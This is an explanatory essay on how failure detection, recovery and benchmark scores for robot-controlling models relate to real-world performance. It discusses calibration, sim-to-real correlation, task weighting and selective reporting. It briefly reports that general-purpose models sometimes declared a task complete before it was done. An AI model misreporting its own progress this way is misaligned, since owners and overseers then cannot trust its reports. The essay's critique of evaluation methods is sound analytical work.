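If the tester calibrates the detector in a bright kitchen and the robot then works in a dim one, the attempts are no longer exchangeable. The dim images may raise the score of every attempt, including the successful ones, and the calibration then no longer limits the false-alarm rate. To restore the guarantee, the tester needs successful attempts from the dim kitchen, but a detector is most useful in new kitchens where nobody has recorded any attempts yet.

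FAIL-Detect, a method from Xu and colleagues, learns to detect failures using only successful demonstrations. Its most consistent score comes from a network trained to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. Observations that produce improbable noise count as unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues tested several scores by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. With the best score picked for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a physical two-armed robot. A builder who had to choose one score beforehand would do somewhat worse.

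In simulation, thresholds calibrated with the camera in its usual place still worked after the camera moved. The physical robot had to fold a crumpled towel lying next to an unfamiliar spatula, or wipe up a spill with a towel in a new colour. On these tasks, most scores did worse with thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions, and in some cases they flagged nearly all the successful attempts as failures.

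Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. That may be right for a robot working near people, but an owner who wants a folded towel would still object to an alarm on nearly every attempt that folded it.

Calibrating separately for each changed scene helped, but the researchers had only 13 successful rollouts with the crumpled towel for setting the width of the threshold. A 14th success has a 1 in 14 chance of exceeding all 13, so the method can guarantee a false-alarm rate of about 7% at best, not the nominal 5%.

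### Detectors that use the policy's internal activity

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the internal activity of a VLA. Because the network learns from both failed and successful rollouts, it doesn't have to treat everything unfamiliar as a failure. The table shows results averaged over several VLAs in simulation. Each number is the probability, in percent, that a failed rollout gets a higher failure score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50.

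| Detector | Tasks used to train it | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Xu and colleagues' noise-based score, adapted | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |

SAFE lost 3 to 5 points on tasks it had not been trained on, while the adapted noise-based score lost almost 9. This supports the idea that failures on different tasks have something in common inside a VLA. But the "unseen" LIBERO tasks were new only to the detector, since the VLAs had been fine-tuned on LIBERO. The result is therefore little evidence of how well SAFE detects failure when the policy itself is in unfamiliar conditions.

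The same work tested SAFE on a physical arm, with 60 rollouts of each of 13 tasks. In the two failures it illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE under changes to the scene and the wording of instructions. Adding rollouts with distracting objects and paraphrased instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data improved detection in simulation and on a physical robot. This makes the calibration data more like the conditions the developer expects, but it can't restore the guarantee for changes the developer didn't anticipate.

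Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α and catches at least a share β of failures early. They train the detector only on the part of a failed rollout before the failure, so that it learns to recognize what leads up to a dropped mug, for example, rather than the dropped mug itself.

On tasks like those used for calibration, both limits held in every run where the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of such runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for the other detectors.

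### Recovering from a mistake

Many policies continue with the next step after a mistake instead of correcting it. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), for example, a robot fails to grasp a bowl and then moves its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl should go. General-purpose models can also stop too early. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports 25 episodes in which the model marked the task complete before the simulator did. In 11 failed attempts to push a cube with a stick, the robot was still holding the stick.

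*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tracked failed actions by general-purpose models across 12 benchmarks. On average, the models recovered from 38% of failed actions within ten further actions and from 64% by the end of the episode. Recovery is a normal part of these systems' work, since 55% of successful episodes contained at least one failed action. The success rate was 86% in episodes without a failed action, 72% with one or two, and 49% with three or more. Harder tasks probably cause both more failed actions and more failed episodes, so the failed actions themselves may explain only part of this decline.

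*AEGIS* (2026) switches control to a stronger policy when an alarm goes off, but warns that accurately predicting a failure does not guarantee preventing it. The stronger policy may help whenever it takes over, so a fair test of such a system has to compare switching after an alarm with switching at other times.

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) tested a pretrained policy on putting an object in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 56% of 25 normal attempts and in less than half of the attempts with disturbances. Adding a method for handling disturbances raised the success rate in disturbed attempts to 60%. The testers eventually removed each disturbance, so the robot did not have to finish the task with it still present.

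### Asking a person

A robot may also avoid a mistake by asking before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a calibrated method for deciding when to ask. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and conformal calibration selects a subset that should contain a correct one with a chosen probability. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, it should ask which one, because the wrong bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

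In the mug task, the robot might ask which of two cupboards to use. A stricter guarantee makes it keep more options and ask more often. The guarantee again depends on new requests resembling the ones used for calibration. It also covers only the choice of action, so the robot could choose the right cupboard and still drop the mug.

Few robot benchmarks give credit for asking for help. One exception is REAL-Bench, from *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), where 65 of the 241 tasks have deliberately ambiguous instructions that a simulated user can clarify.

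### Interventions during a task

Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, test recovery and interventions along with other abilities that a household robot needs. They reconstructed a real home in simulation and varied it to make 50 layouts. The robot has two arms and a moving base. The benchmark tests five abilities separately:

- To test whether a robot can find tasks without instructions, the benchmark gives it a general request, such as preparing for guests, and notes about the household. The robot has to touch the objects that need attention. If there are N of them, it may touch at most N + 2 objects.
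- In the context test, the robot must touch the one object that fits a description, such as an umbrella for someone who wants their shoulders to stay dry. The first object it touches decides the result.
- Manipulation covers 18 short tasks and 8 long ones with explicit instructions.
- Recovery has five variants. Four start just after a missed grasp and one starts with a cup lying on its side.
- Robustness has six variants with changes during the task.

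In three of the six robustness variants, the robot has to pour coffee beans into a machine. A human hand moves the bag of beans before the robot reaches it, pushes the machine while the robot is pouring, or does both. In a fourth, the hand moves a product on a shelf as the robot reaches for it. In the last two, the lighting changes while the robot picks up a product or presses the button on the coffee machine.

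The table gives scores out of 100 from 30 attempts at each task. The scores for manipulation, recovery and robustness include partial credit. The last column covers four open-ended scenarios, such as preparing dinner, that combine several abilities.

| System | Finding tasks | Context | Manipulation | Recovery | Robustness | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.2 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 20.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
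| InternVLA-A1.5, another VLA | 0.7 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 23.2 | 44.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 35.2 | 38.3 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing code | 24.5 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 44.2 | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, writing code | 36.5 | 80.0 | 29.2 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| InternVLA with corrections by Astra | 4.3 | 23.3 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 45.4 | 3.7 |
| Astra, using both code and InternVLA | 37.2 | 73.3 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 50.8 | 15.4 |

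The VLAs hardly ever identified tasks on their own. Combining Astra's code with InternVLA gave the best results overall, but scored only 15.4 points in the open-ended scenarios. Having Astra check and correct InternVLA's movements raised the recovery score by just 1.4 points.

InternVLA scored four times as high on robustness as on manipulation, but this doesn't mean that a hand moving the machine helped it. The robustness tests use only a few of the tasks, and the published scores don't include those tasks without the disturbance.

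The recovery scores are also hard to interpret. In the four missed-grasp variants, the robot starts next to an object it has supposedly just failed to grasp, so it could succeed by picking the object up as usual, without recognising that anything had gone wrong. A stricter test would make the robot miss during its own attempt, for instance by moving the bag as the gripper closes, and then check whether it looks for the bag or goes on to pour from an empty hand.

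The context scores depend on physical control as well as reasoning. Astra scored 38.3 when it controlled the arm by code alone and 73.3 when it could also use InternVLA. The same model interprets the request in both setups, so many of the failures with code alone probably came from accidentally touching the wrong object or not reaching an object in time.

In the open-ended scenarios, InternVLA spent 88% of its time idle or in unproductive repetition, compared with 34% for Astra's code and 12% for the combined system. Mao and colleagues found that agents that write code often planned suitable tasks but got stuck retrying one of them, much like the weaker planners in AsgardBench. Letting Astra improve its own tools over ten rounds of practice raised its recovery score from 22.0 to 31.4 and its robustness score from 27.1 to 46.5. It practised on the same families of tasks as the test, so these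 gains may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

Mao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a physical robot in the original home. InternVLA's robustness score fell from 42.7 in simulation to 30.0, and its recovery score fell from 20.8 to 15.0. Both of Astra's scores changed by less than three points.

### What a test should reward

RobotAgentBench rewards progress on a task. Its action space contains only movements, so the robot can't ask a question. An open-ended episode ends after 120 simulated seconds without progress. A robot that permanently stops pouring when a hand appears earns no more than one that makes the same progress and then carelessly bumps the hand. Scoring only harm would be no better, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

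A tester can count both by giving each outcome a cost. Suppose a share p of attempts would fail without a detector. The detector stops a share r of these in time and also stops a share f of the attempts that would have succeeded. If a stop costs 1 and a failure costs k, the average cost per attempt is

$$C = pr + (1-p)f + kp(1-r)$$

With p = 0.2, r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the costs are as follows.

| Cost of a failure (k) | Never stop | Use the detector | Always stop |
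|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a mug left on the counter | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 10, a broken mug | 2.00 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 50, a flooded kitchen | 10.00 | 2.24 | 1 |

The same detector is a nuisance if failures are harmless, useful if they break mugs, and inadequate if they flood the kitchen. No single value of k suits every owner, but if a benchmark reports p, r and f, owners can work out the expected loss for themselves.

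Some common measures hide this trade-off. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but it doesn't count successful attempts that the detector correctly leaves alone. In Rajaprakash and colleagues' tests of π0 on a physical robot, always predicting failure had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for SAFE and 0.54 for their improved version. It scored so high because about 58% of the attempts failed (a figure implied by its F1). Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as that of a detector that never raised an alarm.

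The timing of a stop also matters. *PREFAIL* (2026) predicts failures when a robot carries loose objects at speed. It uses an "intervention timeliness ratio", which rewards a system for preventing failures without stopping the robot needlessly early.

How often an alarm is correct depends on how often the robot fails. With the detector in the example, two out of three alarms are correct when 20% of attempts would fail. In a familiar kitchen where only 2% would fail, about six out of seven alarms are false, even though the detector is just as sensitive. An owner who gets used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a correct one, such as a warning that a mug is about to fall.

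## What a test score says about a robot in use

Suppose a model controlled a simulated robot in a benchmark of household chores and succeeded in 70% of its attempts. Someone who wants to buy a robot that runs this model would like to know how often it will put the mug away in their kitchen. "About 70% of the time" is the right answer only if the following argument works:

1. The model succeeded in 70% of the benchmark's simulated attempts.
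2. A model does about as well on a physical robot as in the simulator.
3. The score belongs to the model, so it stays the same with the software and the body of the robot for sale.
4. The benchmark's tasks and scenes resemble the buyer's chores and kitchen.
5. Therefore, the robot will put the mug away about seven times out of ten.

A buyer could draw a weaker conclusion, for example that this robot will do better than a competitor that scored 50%. The test can be less accurate and still support that conclusion, because an error that affects both robots equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. Most of the evidence in favour of simulators supports only this weaker conclusion.

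### How researchers check a simulator against physical robots

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on physical robots, then compute how closely the two sets of results agree. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies. With n policies and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality. It equals 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The Pearson correlation r uses the scores themselves, and equals 1 only if they lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. Neither requires the scores to be equal. If every policy did exactly half as well in reality as in simulation, both correlations would be 1, and a buyer who expected 70% would get 35%.

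*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, an early and influential comparison of this kind. SIMPLER uses simulated copies of real robot set-ups, and policies' results in the copies correlated strongly with their results on the physical robots. But reconstructing a real scene from photographs can take more than an hour, according to NVIDIA.

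*RoboLab*, NVIDIA's benchmark, uses new scenes rather than copies of existing ones. The policies it compares were trained on DROID's recordings of physical robots, not on RoboLab's simulated images, so a high score can't come from familiarity with the simulator's graphics. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, π0-FAST in 15.5%, π0 in 5.0% and a policy built on PaliGemma in 3.4%.

The physical results came from RoboArena, where volunteers at several institutions compare policies on their own robots. A volunteer chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. A rating system turns many such comparisons into one number per policy. In the Elo system, known from chess, a policy with rating R<sub>A</sub> should beat one with rating R<sub>B</sub> with probability

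$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons. Such ratings are purely relative. A policy that finishes 10% of its tasks can be far ahead of one that finishes 2%, and its owner would still have to put most of the mugs away.

Four policies had both a RoboLab score and a RoboArena rating. Their order was the same in both (ρ = 1.00), and the Pearson correlation was 0.68. *RoboLab* concludes that its scores are a useful proxy for real-world quality.

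Four policies are very few for this conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of four policies agree completely one time in 24. π0 and the PaliGemma policy were also only about 19 successes apart in 1,200 simulated rollouts each, and if they had swapped places, ρ would have been 0.8. As for the Pearson correlation, four unrelated pairs of numbers give a value at least this far from zero about a third of the time. (Even a perfect simulator might not reach 1 here, because ratings and success rates are on different scales.)

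These policies were also easy to rank because π0.5 succeeded more than five times as often as π0. A developer choosing between two policy versions that differ by five points can learn little from agreement across such a wide range.

### Agreement on policies and agreement on shifts

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much a distribution shift lowers their performance. Suppose a tester runs two policies in a simulator and in a real kitchen, under the usual lamp and a dim one, and gets these invented success rates, in percent.

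| Policy | Simulator, usual lamp | Simulator, dim lamp | Kitchen, usual lamp | Kitchen, dim lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 10 |

Policy A is ahead in every column, so the two rankings are the same. But the dim lamp lowers each policy's score by 5 points in the simulator and 40 in the kitchen. This could happen if the simulator only darkens the image, because a real camera in dim light also produces noise and motion blur.

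To validate a simulator for shifts, a tester has to compare how much each shift lowers each policy's success rate in simulation and in the real world. Li, Hsu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and reported that SIMPLER reflected the policies' sensitivity to various shifts. That result is encouraging, but it covers policies from 2024 and scenes built to match particular real ones. The comparison between RoboLab and RoboArena uses only overall scores, and *RoboLab* leaves agreement on single tasks to future work.

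RoboLab's analysis of which shifts matter most is therefore evidence about behaviour in the simulator. The developers took two simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and randomly varied the positions of cameras and objects, the lighting and the textures. They then trained a network to estimate which settings θ were typical of successful attempts:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

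If the program draws all settings equally often, the distribution of settings among successful attempts is highest where the robot succeeds most. For the wrist camera, this distribution peaked sharply at the normal position. π0.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts with the wrist camera displaced and in 85% with the external camera displaced. The rates were 25% and 45% for π0-FAST, and 10% and 50% for π0.

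LIBERO-Plus found that moving the external camera alone could make a policy fail. The training data may explain the difference. DROID's recordings come from many laboratories with external cameras in different places, while LIBERO's camera never moves. So the DROID result doesn't mean that moving the external camera is safe for robots in general.

The paper's statement that models succeeded in 90–100% of attempts under changed lighting is also too broad. It holds for π0.5, but π0-FAST and π0 each succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light, and π0 failed every attempt with strong shadows or overexposure.

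A buyer can't predict a robot's real-world score by subtracting a fixed amount from its simulation score, because the difference varies between models. In RobotAgentBench's physical tests, InternVLA's robustness score was almost 13 points lower than in simulation, while GPT-6 Astra's changed by less than three points.

Some simulators also misrepresent how people behave. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers did not always do so, and this small difference had a large effect on the performance of the company's algorithms. A kitchen simulator that leaves out the family simplifies human behavior even more.

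### One model, five scores

RoboLab also provides an unusually clear test of whether a score depends only on the model. Several teams ran GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab's 120 tasks, and none of the results below is a mistake.

| Set-up | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, standard budget | 57.1 |
| NVIDIA, "direct policy" | 66.3 |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, ten times the budget | 69.2 |
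| NVIDIA, "agentic policy" in a continuous coding session | 74.8 |
| *Embo-Harness* | 83.3 |

The 57.1% and 69.2% come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), and NVIDIA's two figures come from unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The lowest and highest scores are 26 points apart. The best specialised robot model on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 51.0%, so Astra was ahead in all five set-ups, but its lead ranged from 6 to 32 points.

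Some of these scores are expensive to achieve. unwire.hk reports that NVIDIA's agentic policy used 30.9 million tokens, or about $36.40, per completed task. The direct policy cost $1.96 per completed task but took an average of 18.56 seconds per model call, so a mug chore that needed 20 calls would include more than six minutes of waiting. π0.5 succeeded in only 28.0% of attempts, but it computes its movements in milliseconds.

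Better software can also make a robot cheaper to run. In Robocurve's bottle experiment, new control software raised Astra's successes from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Laurente-Ticong reports that the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. A buyer who knew only that a robot "uses GPT-6 Astra" could not predict its success rate or running costs.

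In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that a score depends as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the language model. They tested models on several robot bodies and through several interfaces, in which a model could command the motors directly, write a control program in Python, train its own controller by reinforcement learning, or give instructions to a pretrained policy.

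On kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, models that commanded each movement of the robot's hand succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. Models that supervised a VLA did far better, but still worse than the VLA alone. Earlier models interfered with the VLA enough to cancel most of its advantage, while the best recent ones preserved most of it and helped with tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself. A company that adds a general-purpose model to a good policy may end up with a worse robot, at least on tasks the policy already handles.

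The robot's body also made a large difference. Several models wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The starting position mattered too. When Berman and colleagues randomised this position so that the four-legged robot sometimes lay on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

In the tests of direct control, the simulator paused while the model computed its next command. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands per second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues present these scores as an upper bound. A legged robot under such a model's direct control would fall over long before it received the second command. The pause matters less for an arm bolted to a counter, which can hold still while the model computes.

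### A humanoid with time to practise

AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026), tests whether models can learn a task in a few attempts and then do it somewhere else. A model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. Keeping only the notes and code it wrote, it then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

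GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the nine models with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include partial credit. According to Laurente-Ticong, Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

Neither number describes how Astra would do at a typical chore. It got full marks on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse. If that means ten successes out of ten on each, those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The task closest to putting a mug away was loading a dishwasher, and in 90 attempts the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack.

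How a robot succeeds at one task can also limit how well that success predicts its performance on another. Every time the robot managed to put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. These successes are weak evidence that it can put mugs in a cupboard, where it has to get them through the door and past other mugs.

The perfect scores for walking also depended on the harness, in which a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced and the models only had to decide where to go. In Anthropic's tests of the same type of humanoid, models had to write or train the controller themselves, and none could make it stand up. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, but the supplied balance controller is the most obvious reason for the difference in results.

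On Anthropic's simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that older and newer models were mostly about equally good on the first try, but the newer ones improved more in later attempts. A benchmark with five practice runs may therefore show larger differences between models than an owner would notice with a robot that has to rinse the mug correctly the first time. Scoring the practice scenes the same way as the new ones would show how much the changes of room and lighting lower each model's score.

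In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them, including Astra, broke it at least once. Telling a model that an object is fragile evidently does not ensure gentle handling. Without the number of attempts, though, an owner cannot tell whether a model broke the dish one time in three or one time in a hundred, which is an important difference in use.

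### How the choice of tasks determines the ranking

GPT-6.2 Astra scored well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Robotics-Sim, but three days later their order was reversed on Robots' Last Exam. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Fable completed five of the exam's 16 workflows with free-floating grippers, while Astra completed one. That difference could be chance (p is about 0.17 if we ignore that both models attempted the same workflows). It could also be real, since making a latte with two grippers and playing the piano with a humanoid require different skills.

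A benchmark score is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where s<sub>k</sub> is the success rate on one kind of task and w<sub>k</sub> is that kind's share of the benchmark. Suppose robot A succeeds in 90% of tasks that mostly require general knowledge and 30% of tasks that require precise movement, while robot B succeeds in 50% and 60%. A comes first if knowledge tasks make up more than three sevenths of the benchmark, about 43%, and B comes first if they make up less. Neither robot has to change for the ranking to reverse.

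Astra ranked first on RoboDojo, but a couple more precision tasks might have put another model ahead, according to Understanding Robots.

An average can also hide changes between versions of a model. On Anthropic's eleven navigation tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same overall as Opus 4.6. Its score for noticing and correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, but its score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. An owner who upgraded because the average hadn't fallen could end up with a robot that gets stuck behind glass doors more often.

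*Robots' Last Exam* takes its workflows from O*NET, a US government classification of occupations. That is a better basis than the designers' own preferences, but no selection can match every owner's mix of chores. Publishing the results for each task would be more useful, as *RoboLab* does for groups of tasks. On *RoboLab*, π0.5 scores 28.0% overall, but 65.7% on tasks that involve counting and 10.0% on tasks that depend on what an object is for or how to hold it. Buyers can weight these separate results to fit their own homes.

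### Which results become public

Even an accurate result can mislead if it is one of many and nobody publishes the others. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 50%, runs 20 rollouts of each, and announces the best result. On average, the announced rate will be about 63%, although no version is better than the others.

It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena, a physical leaderboard, but often did not complete all their assigned comparisons. It discusses this as a form of benchmark hacking.

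Unfinished comparisons bias a rating only if they are not a random sample. Suppose a policy is as good as its rivals and would win 50 of 100 comparisons. If 20 of the comparisons it would have lost are abandoned, it wins 50 of 80, a lead of about 89 Elo points. Blind testing makes it harder for a team to abandon comparisons that its own policy is losing, but the team may recognise its policy from the way the arm moves. Requiring volunteers to submit every comparison they start, or counting an abandoned comparison as a loss for both policies, would reduce the incentive to abandon them selectively.

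Money is at stake in these rankings. When RoboArena got a new leader, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* covered the change alongside Chinese robot companies' funding rounds.

Videos are even more selective, because a company can film all day and publish the best minute. Rivière and Denain therefore give some weight to an uncut, hour-long video of Figure's humanoid sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The video includes the robot's hesitations and recoveries, and shows that it was about four times slower than an average worker. But the company did not demonstrate the robot on other types of package, so the video doesn't show how well it would handle them.

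### From the test to one particular home

The robots that work reliably today mostly work in places that people have arranged for them. Rivière and Denain reviewed tasks in industry, homes and navigation in February 2026 and sorted them into five stages, from early research to production deployment. Picking varied items in warehouses had reached production deployment, with a reliability above 99% according to the roboticists they interviewed. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, works in an area without people, barely moves from its spot, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Under such conditions a test score can predict performance well, because the company can keep the warehouse similar to the test.

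Conditions in a household change as its members buy new pans, move the furniture and leave mugs in odd places. Rivière and Denain found that robots had shown reasonable reliability in unfamiliar homes for only two of the six household tasks they reviewed, folding laundry and tidying. Even for these tasks, robots had yet to show that they could handle unfamiliar appliance controls or unexpected states of objects, such as dried food instead of fresh. For the other four, transfer was essentially untested. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a robot can transfer a skill unless someone has shown it explicitly.

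Figure's September trial of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 new homes came closer to showing this. The robot completed 56% of its attempts, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining. These are the company's own figures, but they come from physical robots doing whole tasks in unfamiliar homes, so they avoid several of the problems with simulated scores.

The trial tested tidying, towel folding and bed making in new homes, after the robot had trained on the same chores elsewhere. It is therefore little evidence about how the robot would do with a mug. The gap between 56% and 9% measures how much pretraining helps in an unfamiliar home. It is not a success drop, which is the difference between success in the training homes and success in new ones.

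A buyer has only one home, and the average over 30 homes may not describe it. If the robot succeeded 90% of the time in half of the homes and 22% in the other half, the average would be 56%, but no owner would get that rate. Someone with a dark kitchen and a stiff cupboard door may get the lower rate every day. The results for each home would show how widely the rates vary, and a trial in the buyer's own kitchen would help show which rate to expect there. The trial would have to be fairly long, because a robot that puts the mug away in ten attempts out of ten could still have a true success rate of only 69%.
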